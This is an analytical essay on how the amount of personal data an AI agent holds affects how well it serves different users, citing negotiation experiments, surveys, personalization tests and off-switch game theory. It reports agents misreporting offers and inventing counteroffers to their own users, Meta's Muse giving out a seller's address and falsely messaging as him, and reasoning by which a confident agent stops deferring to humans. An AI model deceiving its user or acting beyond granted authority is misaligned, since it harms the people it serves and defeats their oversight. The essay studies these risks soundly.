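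Even so, the experiment shows why having the worse agent needn't harm a person. A neighbour's better agent can benefit both sides by finding a trade that neither had thought of. But when it bargains over the price of a bicycle, any gain for the neighbour is a loss for the other person. Most real deals involve some of each. Selling an unwanted bike helps both people, and the price determines how they share the benefit.

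### None of these trials varied the personal data

Project Deal varied the model, Agentic Interactions varied who wrote the instructions, and Choose Your Agent varied how much control people kept. In Project Deal, everyone had the same kind of short interview. Some people said more than others, but Anthropic didn't assign or compare how much each person said. The other two told participants what to value, so a person's own history was irrelevant to how well they did. These trials show that unequal agents can produce unequal outcomes, but not that holding more data about someone makes an agent better at representing them.

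No trial with real users appears to have compared agents given different amounts of personal data. The closest experiment, reported in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), used simulated users and covered 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games. In one version, the agent received a written description of its user's private information, such as how much each item was worth to them, and negotiated alone. In the other, it had to get this information by talking to the user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who could also answer questions during the negotiation and had to approve the final deal.

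Agents that could talk to a user won 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user took part only in an opening conversation, and there was no gain when the user gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

Agents with a simulated user beat agents without one. More data about preferences can't explain the difference, because the agents without a user already had all the private information. The simulated user was a capable model that could suggest tactics and refuse a poor deal, and a tired person checking a phone might help much less.

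The pattern across games is some further evidence that the gain came from tougher bargaining. The two largest gains were 36%, in a simple game about the price of one good, and 26%, in a game about splitting $100. But price alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the gain was 12% in haggling over a bicycle and only 1% over a used car. The average gain was close to zero in the two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently, which is where understanding what the user wants should matter most.

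Agents also misled the users they talked to. They did so in 14.3% of games, for example by reporting an offer as $52 when it was $48, or by claiming to have sent a counteroffer that they hadn't sent. This was unrelated to how much money the agents won, so a user couldn't have detected it from the result. Approval screens offer limited protection, since a user who approves a deal often has only the agent's account of it. Pan and colleagues used another model to identify these cases, so the exact rate is uncertain.

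### A stranger outside the house

Outside experiments, the evidence so far includes individual reports like that of Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto. In late September 2026, Robb let Meta's Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, partly to see what it would do. Within a day, as Grantham-Philips reported in October, Muse had agreed to a sale and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the deal.

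Robb later learned that he had given Muse an "always allow" permission when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile. He had put his pickup address in a template for replies to buyers. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before it accepted an offer or gave out the address.

Muse had enough data here. The address was correct, and a buyer collecting an item needs it. The mistake was about authority, because Muse acted on permission that Robb didn't think he had given. More data might have prevented the false message, since his phone's location would have shown that he was out. But Muse could also have avoided it by asking him, or by not claiming to know where he was. And without his address, Muse couldn't have sent anyone to his house.

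This is one man's experience, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many sales Muse had handled and how many had gone wrong, including those nobody reported. Press reports also favour dramatic failures, such as a stranger at the door late at night, over minor ones, such as a bike sold for $27 too little.

Robb had a similar problem with another item. Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error. The agent in the bargaining example accepted too little because it had to guess what its user would need, whereas Muse had the figure and didn't stick to it. Robb could at least check the offer against his minimum, which someone who had left the price to the agent couldn't have done.

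## Who becomes data-rich, and what deployed assistants do with the data

The fourth link in the argument is that people whose assistants hold a lot of data about them tend to belong to different groups from people whose assistants hold little. Muse and OpenAI's dots have been available for only about three months, so most of the evidence concerns chatbots. That evidence is still useful because a new dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user.

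### Who uses chatbots

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49% use chatbots. Use differs most by age and income. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Among upper-income adults, 66% use them, compared with 41% of lower-income adults.

Black, Hispanic and White adults use chatbots at nearly the same rate, between 46% and 49%, while 70% of Asian adults use them. Men and women use them at similar rates, 50% and 47%, but 27% of men use one every day, compared with 20% of women. Daily use is probably a better guide to how much a company knows about someone than whether they use a chatbot at all.

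The survey's table of chatbot use has no rows for disability or language, and its figure for Asian adults covers only English speakers. These gaps are serious because people who struggle with websites or official English might gain a lot from an agent.

The age gap may be partly a delay. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has an appendix that gives the share of each age group that has used ChatGPT in each year:

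| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

People aged 30–49 are now about a year behind the youngest group, and those aged 50–64 are two to three years behind. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 29 points to 48, then fell to 42. Some of that fall may be due to Pew changing the question in 2026. Starting a year late does little lasting harm if most of the benefit comes from the first few records, as it did in the taxi example. But four in five people over 65 haven't started. The income gap could last longer than the age gap because some of the better agents cost money, though these figures don't show how the income gap has changed.

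Users also differ in how much they confide in chatbots. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults found that a third of AI users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, and that 56% of AI enthusiasts do. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and didn't weight its results, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If enthusiasts do confide more, assistants hold more data about them than their heavier use alone would produce.

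### Having no data and refusing to give it

Some people have little data for an assistant to use because they have never had the chance to build it up, and others because they don't want to. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots why, six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. Most non-users therefore seem to be staying away by choice, though some may be uninterested because nobody has shown them how to use a chatbot.

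Many adults use chatbots even though they expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Roughly seven in ten adults expect this and 49% use chatbots, so at least about a fifth of all adults must do both. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to think that AI will be bad for them personally.

Some refusals are also easy to reverse. In April and May 2025, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues ran a field test with 800 Americans, which they report in *Personalization Double Binds*. They invited the ChatGPT users in the test to share the notes that ChatGPT had saved about them, which included health histories, illegal drug use and details about friends and children. An earlier version of the paper, *Personalization in Practice*, reports that a randomly chosen half of the participants were offered an extra $0.40 to share their notes, and that they were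 twice as likely to do so. Perhaps the 40 cents was worth more to them than their privacy, or perhaps it only made up for the trouble of an optional upload. Either way, a company that offered a discount for access to someone's mail would probably get a lot of it, and perhaps the most from people who were short of money.

Many data-rich users never made a choice. In the later version, Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the people they asked didn't know ChatGPT kept such notes. Even among those it had notes about, 55% didn't know. After reading their notes, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might, but 91% said they would keep using memory. By the end of the study, after people had seen personalized answers to a series of questions, only 26% wanted to keep personalization on.

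Wang and colleagues conclude that experience changes people's minds far more than information does. They may be right, but they had told all participants to turn personalization on for the study, so some may just have wanted their old settings back.

Asking a chatbot what it knows about a user is less reliable than reading its notes. ChatGPT said it didn't know the user's name 39% of the time when the name was in its settings. When users hadn't entered a name there, it gave one 24% of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong.

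More than half of the Black women, Black men, White women and White men in the survey also said they would turn on each of four kinds of personalization, including memory of past chats. This is some evidence against a large gap by race or sex. Older, poorer or disabled people might still answer differently, and the participants were mostly aged 25–44 and comfortable enough with technology to take paid surveys online.

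Refusal probably also varies by country. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that distrust of AI is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries, while net trust averages about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia. When an assistant has little data about a user, deliberate refusal is therefore a less likely explanation in Nairobi than in London.

### What 800 people's own chatbots recommended

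Researchers usually test personalization on invented users. In the field test, Wang and colleagues instead had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 standard questions into their own accounts and send back the answers. Seven questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, haircuts and restaurants. The survey had covered the same subjects, so the team could compare what people wanted with what the chatbots did.

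People wanted personalization for some requests much more than others. In the survey, 66% wanted it for what to make for dinner, but only 21% for a piece of Python code. To measure what the chatbots did, Wang and colleagues took the five most common recommendations for each question and calculated

personalization = 1 − (average share of users who got each of the five)

If everyone gets the same five films, the score is zero. By this measure, the chatbots personalized most subjects more than people wanted. But chatbots vary their answers by chance, so two users with identical histories could get different films, and the formula would count that as personalization. The share of people who want personalization is also hard to compare with the share of recommendations that are unusual.

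The measure overstates how much chatbots personalize, so the two cases where it still showed too little personalization are more convincing. In the first, ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people. It suggested Ethiopian food to four people, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one. In the second, which covered dating apps, it recommended an app aimed at queer people to 14 of 77 queer users, and BLK, an app for Black singles, to 6 of 189 Black users. When ChatGPT did tailor its answers, its choices were often wrong. It recommended Grindr, which mostly queer men use, to 60 people, of whom two were queer men.

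Answers differed little by race or sex, and most of the 22 comparisons planned in advance showed no statistically significant difference. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, which is little cause for concern. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods. The cards it suggested to men seemed to have slightly higher fees, and the neighbourhoods slightly higher incomes, but Wang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

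They then repeated the questions with invented users, adding a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of White ones. In the field test, where half of the 400 ChatGPT users were Black, it recommended the film to one person. A label in the prompt is evidently a much stronger cue than the same fact somewhere in a person's history. Experiments with invented users, including the 32 versions of Alex, may therefore exaggerate how differently assistants treat real people. The Alex result is less prone to this problem than a test with a one-line label, because the agents had to look up the finances themselves, but the files were designed to make those finances unmistakable.

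The field test compared groups rather than people with long and short histories, so it can't show whether more data got anyone better answers. The chatbots tested were also much weaker than today's, and ChatGPT then relied mainly on its saved notes. It can now draw on every past conversation, which gives it more ways to help users and to stereotype them.

### Too generic or too stereotyped

Black respondents worried more than White respondents about generic answers (6.2 vs. 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10) and much more about stereotyped ones (6.4 vs. 3.6). They wanted answers to take account of race on 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White respondents. Women worried slightly more than men about generic answers (5.7 vs. 5.3) and much more about stereotyped ones (5.6 vs. 3.6).

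Wang and colleagues describe a "personalization double bind" in which a Black user gets answers designed for someone else if she turns personalization off, but may be reduced to her race if she turns it on. The field test supports the first half of this better than the second, because the chatbots recommended Italian food to nearly everyone and *Black Panther* to almost nobody. People do fear being stereotyped, and that could keep them from sharing data even if the chatbots of 2025 rarely gave them cause for it.

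*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) extends the argument to safety. An assistant could in theory learn what harms each user by noticing what upsets them. Cha objects that some users would have to do more than others to get the same protection. Users whose views match the defaults rarely have to correct anything, while users whose views differ have to put up with bad answers, explain what was wrong with them, and hope the explanation has some effect. They may also have to reveal their religion, disability or immigration history to get answers that other people get without revealing anything. Even if they don't mention these, the assistant might infer them from what they object to.

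Cha's paper argues this without measuring it, but the model by Castro and colleagues, in which people with unusual tastes had to put in more effort to get a good fit, gives it some support. Cha adds a second burden, the loss of privacy, which that model leaves out. The burdens also fall hardest on people with good reason to distrust whoever collects the data. Cha's example is Indigenous communities, many of which see data collection as a continuation of older kinds of extraction. Someone in that position who refuses to share her data has chosen to do so, but more fortunate users never have to make that choice.

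The defaults serve some minority groups well and others badly. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) compares how well models guard against hateful content about different groups. In the largest models, the defence rate for Black people was at least 0.15 above the average, while for people with physical disabilities it was 0.07 to 0.20 below. Models also protected Mexican people well and Chinese people poorly. Developers seem to have trained their models to protect particular groups, so how well a group is protected may depend mostly on how much attention it has received.

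Telling the assistant more doesn't reliably help. In Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues' *Safe for Whom?* (2026), evaluators who didn't know a vulnerable user's circumstances rated advice 5 out of 7 for safety, while those who did rated the same advice 3, or somewhat unsafe. When the researchers added the kind of details that people say they would disclose, safety didn't improve significantly. To get safe advice, these users might have to reveal more than they would normally think to.

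Cha proposes letting users flag harmful answers during a conversation and adopt descriptions of harm that other people have already written, so that nobody has to explain everything from scratch. Another approach is to improve the defaults. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that training on judgments from a wider range of people made models safer. Better defaults require no effort from individual users, but their benefit is limited because members of a group disagree with each other. Two people of the same race may react in opposite ways to a recommendation based on race, so no default will suit both.

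### One sentence in memory

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested how a little personal data affects an agent. Hagar built TRACE, a tool for changing one part of an agent at a time while recording everything it reads and does, and gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that spread a false claim or conspiracy theory. Only the agent's memory of the user changed, and it was either empty or held a note of one or two sentences. Each combination of model, question and memory ran ten times, for 3,000 runs in total.

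Notes that the user "likes to read" a particular publisher had the strongest effect, putting that publisher among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100. With GPT-6 Luna, a right-leaning publisher's share rose from 8% to 58%. A note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect.

Hagar measured political balance by taking the number of right-leaning sources among the first three, subtracting the number of left-leaning ones, and dividing by the number of sources. Without memory, all six models leaned left, with scores from −0.10 to −0.36. Telling the agent the user was a Republican moved the score right by 0.125 on average, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. Telling it the user was a Democrat moved the score left by only 0.035, which could be due to chance.

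The same kind of fact made a clear difference for the Republican user and hardly any for the Democrat. Hagar suggests that the sources already leaned left, so there was less room to move them further that way. An agent with no data about its user gives a Democrat roughly the sources she would get anyway, but gives a Republican a different list from the one an informed agent would give. Missing data matters most to people whom the default doesn't suit, as the statistical model predicted. But no real users took part, so the experiment can't show whether Republicans want more right-leaning sources when they ask who will win the Senate.

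The models didn't appear to guess people's politics from their jobs. College professors in the US are mostly Democrats and real estate brokers mostly Republicans, but neither occupation had a significant effect. This is mildly reassuring about stereotyping, at least when the agent has only one weak clue.

The most worrying note described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. Adding this note increased citations of the false or conspiratorial article by 6.3 points on average. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited the article in 54% of answers, up from 24% with no memory. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 6% to 20%, a rise that could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cited it slightly less often with the note than without, and the OpenAI models never cited it. An answer can cite an article in order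 to refute it, so these figures measure exposure more than endorsement. The note also combined distrust with an interest in a theory, and a user working on a theory might reasonably want to see what its supporters have written.

If the effect is real, though, it resembles the insurance example, in which Ana got the plan she already liked. The user may never notice it, because she sees only her own list of sources.

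TRACE runs on an open-source agent framework and doesn't copy any commercial product. A real memory also holds many notes, and a single note would probably have less influence among hundreds. But an agent starts to treat a user differently once it has even a little data about her, as the experiment with Alex's first two emails also suggested.

### Which gap a remedy would close

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the reasons people could have unequal agents into three kinds. Availability is whether someone has an agent at all. Quality includes the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, tools and disposition. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. The difference between Opus and Haiku in Anthropic's market was in quality.

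Personal data isn't on the list. Two people could each have one copy of the same excellent agent and still get different service because of what it knows about them. Sharp and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that an agent's value depends on its user, but their examples are hardware and digital literacy. A policy that gives everyone an equal agent would close all three of their gaps but could leave the data gap open.

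**Portable memory.** In March 2026, researchers, companies and foundations met at Stanford to discuss a Human Context Protocol, which would let people take their data from one assistant to another. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes a design in which each person has a single store of notes about herself. When an app needs data from the store, a control layer checks her permissions, releases only what the task requires and logs the access. She can see each note's date and source, and whether she stated it herself or a model inferred it. In one example, a girl called Alice switches maths apps and lets the new one see her maths record, so from the first day it has data showing that she is good at linear equations and weak on word problems.

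Earlier attempts at personal data stores mostly failed because people had to run the storage themselves and few apps supported it. Stanford HAI argues that the idea is more practical now because people can update their records by talking and agents need to work across many apps. The harder problem is that the companies with the richest records gain the most from keeping them to themselves. An error in a shared store could also affect every app that uses it, whereas today it stays in one app.

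Portability would make it easier to leave a bad agent, and the difficulty of leaving was the weak point in Krier's hope that competition would discipline agents. But Alice benefits because she has months of records to move. A child who has never used a maths app has nothing to bring, and her disadvantage might even grow if Alice's history now helps Alice in every app she tries. Among people whose agents have little data, portability would mainly help those whose records exist but are scattered. In another of the examples, a boy called Ethan moves to a new state, and his new clinic can import his vaccination record at once. People who move often or deal with many agencies may have plenty of data that no single agent can see, and portability could bring it together.

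**Agents that answer only to the user.** In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect most agents to belong to big platforms and serve those platforms' interests. They propose "agent advocates" that would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, an idea close to Krier's. To make these possible, they want governments to fund computing power and open models, regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents, and the industry to adopt common standards.

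Kapoor and colleagues answer several objections to their own plan. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, and a company that builds advocates today could later be tempted by the same profits. Previous efforts to reduce the platforms' power have often failed, and many people may prefer the convenient product. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents have an advantage earlier alternatives lacked, because an agent can use existing sites on its user's behalf without requiring her to leave them. They also want regulation, because this works only while the sites allow agents access.

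Of all the remedies, processing data on the user's own device does the most for people who refuse to share their data. Someone who won't let Meta read her mail might let a program on her own laptop read it. Local processing does nothing directly for someone who has no history, and it could even hurt her. An agent with little data about its user relies on what similar people have wanted, and records that never leave their owners' devices don't help improve that guess. A new user with unusual tastes therefore benefits less from people who share those tastes as more of them protect their data this way.

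**Public agents and vouchers.** Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", a right to some minimum level of help from an AI agent. A government could run an agent itself or pay for people to use private ones, for example with vouchers. They warn that backing a single provider could lock everyone into it, and that strict rules could lead companies to withdraw from smaller countries, leaving people there with no agent. Making agents equal also needs a justification, since societies let rich people hire better lawyers. One possible justification is that agents might come to matter in far more of life than lawyers do, but Sharp and colleagues leave this to further research.

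A voucher gives access to people kept out by the price. The agent starts with no data about them but gathers it if they use it, so the data gap between them and existing users should shrink in time. A voucher would do much less for the six in ten non-users who mainly lack interest, or for people who don't want an agent to hold data about them.

A public agent could do better at filling in official forms and claiming benefits for people entitled to them, tasks that Sharp and colleagues imagine agents doing. Governments already hold tax and benefit records on many people who have never used a chatbot, so an agent with access to those records would have the relevant facts from the start. But people may not want this. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government even to regulate AI effectively, and a claimant who has had trouble with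 the benefits office may be reluctant to give its agent everything the tax office has on them.

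## How an agent can serve a user it knows little about

A voucher can get someone an agent, but on the first day it will have no record of her. The agent can ask her questions, start from what other people want, or leave the decision to her. With any of these, it can over-extrapolate, which means inferring more about a user than the evidence supports. Users with long records have the same problem whenever a new kind of decision comes up.

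### Five minutes of questions

The simplest method is to have a language model interview the user. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model reads a description of the task and the conversation so far, then writes the next question. Afterwards, a model reads the transcript and predicts what the user would choose in new cases.

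The study had 388 participants, who each spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences by one method. Some answered the model's open-ended questions, some answered its yes-or-no questions, and some responded to examples it made up, such as an article about fusion cooking they might want to read. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, in one task, labelled real articles. As test cases, everyone then judged 16 news articles, 28 reasons for stealing a loaf of bread, or 54 email addresses that might be malformed. GPT-4 predicted these judgments, and methods scored higher if they improved its predictions sooner.

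On the tasks about articles and email addresses, a model's open-ended questions did better than every method that didn't use a model's questions. On the task about stealing bread, they did as well as having people write a paragraph. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, which is encouraging for new users who write poor instructions. But each method had only 20 to 30 people per task, and for email addresses the open-ended questions weren't significantly better than asking people nothing.

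An agent can still misunderstand what a user says in an interview. A user who says she likes articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit, or she may want to improve her own serve. If the agent assumes the wrong one, it will keep choosing the wrong articles. Made-up examples help because her reaction to an article about serving technique would show which she meant. Li and colleagues also warn that small amounts of information can predict a wide range of personal traits, so five minutes of answers may reveal more than the user intended.

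Questions might also change what people want, since people work out some preferences only when asked. Li and colleagues found that people who had talked to the model said yes to each test case about as often as people who hadn't. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

### Predicting answers the user never gave

Five minutes is a lot to ask before every errand. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, reduce the number of questions by learning from other users which preferences go together. Their system, CAPE, works in four steps:

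1. It studies complete preference profiles from other people. It might learn, for example, that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.
2. It asks a new user the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about her whole profile the most.
3. It updates its estimates of all her preferences, including those it hasn't asked about, and chooses the next question.
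4. After five questions, it passes a full predicted profile to a language model, which writes the answer.

In one example, CAPE asks two users whether they like a conversational tone. One does, so CAPE next asks him about humour. The other strongly dislikes it, so CAPE asks her about formal definitions. A rival system, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for good final answers, asks both users the same five questions.

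Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. Each simulated user cared about two to four features of an answer, out of 15 that CAPE could ask about. CAPE scored 80.8% on average, against 68.5% for reinforcement learning. These aren't the percentages of users who got what they wanted. They measure

score = (quality − quality of a generic answer) / (quality with the full profile − quality of a generic answer)

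where quality is how well the answer fits the user's preferences, as another language model judges it.

CAPE's advantage looks smaller when compared with asking no questions and giving everyone an answer designed for the average user, which scored 75.5% on average. Five questions therefore gained about five points, and reinforcement learning scored below this baseline. Choosing questions well also mattered less than learning which preferences go together. Five questions chosen by CAPE did about as well as six chosen at random.

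CAPE over-extrapolates when a user's preferences don't fit the usual pattern. A user who wants detail but finds worked examples patronizing still gets examples unless CAPE happens to ask about them. CAPE learns its correlations from the people who supplied complete profiles, so it applies their patterns and averages to any group missing from that data. Bose and colleagues recommend checking the correlations for social bias and note that real users are less consistent than simulated ones.

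### A language model's guess about a stranger

For a new kind of task, there may be no other users to learn from. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to supply the starting assumptions. For a traveller choosing between trains and a car, the model reads a short description ("a woman aged 39–54", commuting, usually in second class) and estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30 francs, each minute is worth half a franc, so a train that is 20 minutes faster is worth 10 francs more to her.

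The system converts such estimates into a prior, which it updates as she makes real choices. Stating trade-offs in money gives the model a scale it can reason about. The test used seven sets of choices that real people had made, mostly in surveys, with 100 test users in each. These are the percentages of choices the methods predicted correctly before seeing any of the user's own:

| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with facts about the user | Survey of other users, with the same facts |
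| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

When the language model had facts about the user, its prior was 5 to 40 points more accurate than an uninformed prior, which assumes that any feature is as likely to attract her as to repel her. The two largest gains, both on travel tasks, somewhat overstate the improvement because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on those tasks. Compared with random guessing, the gains were about 28 and 37 points.

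Facts about the user helped the language model in three cases, but its accuracy was one to four points lower with them in the other four. In those four, the same facts changed the accuracy of the survey-based prior by at most 0.4 points either way. So a buyer's age, sex and income apparently did little to predict which credit card she would choose, but the language model adjusted its guess for them anyway. Differences this small could be chance, but they are consistent with the model over-extrapolating from demographic labels.

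Data from other users remained better than the language model's prior. Arcanjo and colleagues worked out that a company would have to survey between about 6 and 40 people to match the prior on a score that penalizes confident mistakes. Matching it on plain accuracy took about 6 people or fewer for every task except beer. The model's advantage over an uninformed prior also faded as users made choices, and on three tasks a single choice removed the advantage in accuracy.

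If an agent can learn more from a few dozen people than from a language model's general knowledge, a company could improve poor defaults for a group that supplies little data by surveying a few dozen of its members. The survey would cost little, but the new defaults would still not suit members whose tastes differ from the group's.

### What a question is worth

An agent with a reasonable prior still has to decide whether to act on it or ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule from decision theory:

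net value of asking = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now − cost of asking

The agent asks if the net value is positive. Suppose it has to book one of two hotel rooms, A or B, and the wrong one would cost its user $60 in inconvenience. Four in five users prefer A. The agent models how often people want A with a Beta(4,1) distribution, which works as if it had already seen four choices of A and one of B. If a user then chooses A *n* times in a row, the chance that she wants B this time is 1/(5 + *n*), so booking A has an

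expected loss = $60/(5 + *n*)

Say a question takes $5 of the user's attention and always gets a correct answer.

| Earlier choices, all of A | Expected loss without asking | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $12 | Asks |
| 3 | $7.50 | Asks |
| 7 | $5 | Either |
| 10 | $4 | Books A |

The agent asks the new user which room to book and books A for the known user without asking. The new user then always gets the right room, while the known user gets the wrong one once in 15 times. Asking gives the new user higher fidelity than the known user, but answering takes effort worth $5 each time, while the known user loses $4 on average. Without the question, the new user would have lost $12 on average.

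Whether the agent should ask also depends on how much a mistake would cost. If the wrong room cost less than $25, the agent wouldn't ask either user, and if it cost more than $75, it would ask both. It treats them differently only between those amounts. Questions are also a greater burden for some people. Answering one might cost $15 for someone who is ill or working in a second language, so she would be better off if the agent guessed, even though that leaves her with the full $12 loss.

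Answering questions costs unusual users the most. A new user who always wants A answers seven questions before the agent stops asking, at a total cost of $35, while one who always wants B answers 43, at a cost of $215, because under the agent's prior, users who never want A are extremely rare. The agent could avoid nearly all of this cost by asking a better question, such as whether the user always wants B, since one standing instruction can replace dozens of separate answers.

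Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the quantities in the rule by listing what the user might want, assigning each possibility a probability, and simulating her answers to questions. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever confidence fell below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes and would treat an 80% guess about a sandwich like an 80% guess about surgery. In these tests, however, the researchers told the agent how much a question would burden the user, which a real agent would have to estimate for each user.

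### Questions that pay off later

Some questions are worth asking only if the agent can use the answer for several tasks. In an example from *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), asking about a user's seat preference takes 0.15 units of effort, and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers one booking at a time never asks, even though the answer would be worth 0.20 over four bookings.

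One test simulated users, each with 27 attributes, who needed help with a series of tasks. Of the missing preferences worth learning over 20 tasks, about a third were worth learning only because the agent could reuse them. An agent that considered only the current task learned 5% of this third, while one that estimated future use learned 80%. Learning 80% was probably too much, since an agent with perfect knowledge of the future learned only 45%.

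Asking every question produced a worse result than asking none. Over ten tasks, net benefit after subtracting penalties for effort and disclosure was 4.92 with every question, 6.29 with none, and 6.76 with the forward-looking method. The agent that considered only the current task scored 6.66, and the difference between it and the forward-looking method could be chance. These results depend on the size of the penalties the researchers chose. If both had been less than about 40% of the assumed values, asking every question would have beaten asking none.

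Part of a new user's early effort benefits her only if she stays with the agent or can take her answers with her when she leaves. Microsoft advises designers to ask for preferences only when other ways of solving the cold-start problem have failed, and to keep the session short and, if possible, optional.

### Confidence and reversible choices

The rule for asking works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the things it is 80% sure of turn out to be true. An overconfident agent makes worse guesses and skips questions that would have corrected them. If the hotel agent wrongly believes that 95% of users prefer A, it calculates an expected loss of $3 and doesn't ask, though the new user's real expected loss is still $12.

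Language models seem prone to overconfidence when they describe strangers. Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model for a plausible range around each estimate. On the Swiss travel data, they had to make these ranges about 16 times wider before the system could learn from a user's choices as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad range. Asking the model the same question eight times didn't help, because its answers varied much less than its real uncertainty warranted. An agent's stated confidence therefore needs checking against real choices before anyone relies on it.

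An agent can also consider several explanations for a user's behavior without choosing one. Ana may have taken nine flights with one airline because she likes it or because of her employer's policy, and the agent doesn't need to know which until she pays for a flight herself.

Agents often act before they have settled such questions. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests whether agents that see what a user sees can then find the item she means on a website. It reports that in 20 of 23 successes by one model, Terra, at least two readings of the request were still open when the model chose. The same was true of 18 of Gemini's 21 successes. Each model had received a clarifying answer in only one success. The choices made while the request was still ambiguous were probably better than random guesses, but an ordinary success rate counts them the same as choices made by an agent that knew which item the user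 meant.

When an agent has to guess, it can choose something the user can undo. If swapping the hotel room cost only $10, booking A for a new user would have an expected loss of $2, and the agent could skip the question. This assumes she notices the mistake in time to swap. If she notices only half the time, the expected loss is $7 and the agent should ask. Reversible choices therefore protect users less when they don't check what their agent has done.

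### The argument for deferring to the user

Sometimes the agent should leave the decision to the user. The theoretical case for this comes from assistance games, models in which a machine tries to give a person what she wants without knowing exactly what that is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether the action goes ahead. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's uncertainty as a probability distribution over *U*, the action's value to the human, where switching off has a value of zero.

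If the human knows *U*, the action's value to her, and chooses rationally, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it otherwise. Deferring to her is therefore worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least the value of acting or switching off without asking. The robot gains from deferring whenever it thinks she might disagree with what it would have done.

Suppose an agent is considering a purchase that has an 80% chance of being worth $20 to its user and a 20% chance of costing her $60. On average, buying without asking is worth $4, doing nothing is worth zero, and letting her decide is worth $16, because she refuses the purchase when it would cost her money.

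The main objection is that this reason to defer weakens as the agent grows more certain, particularly if people make mistakes. In this example, deferring to the user still beats buying as long as she decides wrongly less than 43% of the time. If, after a long history, the agent puts the chance of a bad purchase at one in 15, deferring is better only if her error rate is below 18%. At one in 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.3%. An agent following this reasoning would eventually stop deferring to anyone who is ever careless. It would do so even if its certainty were mistaken, which is when the user most needs to be able to stop it.

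*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off-switch if the human is fully rational. If she isn't, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, so the paper warns against building such systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

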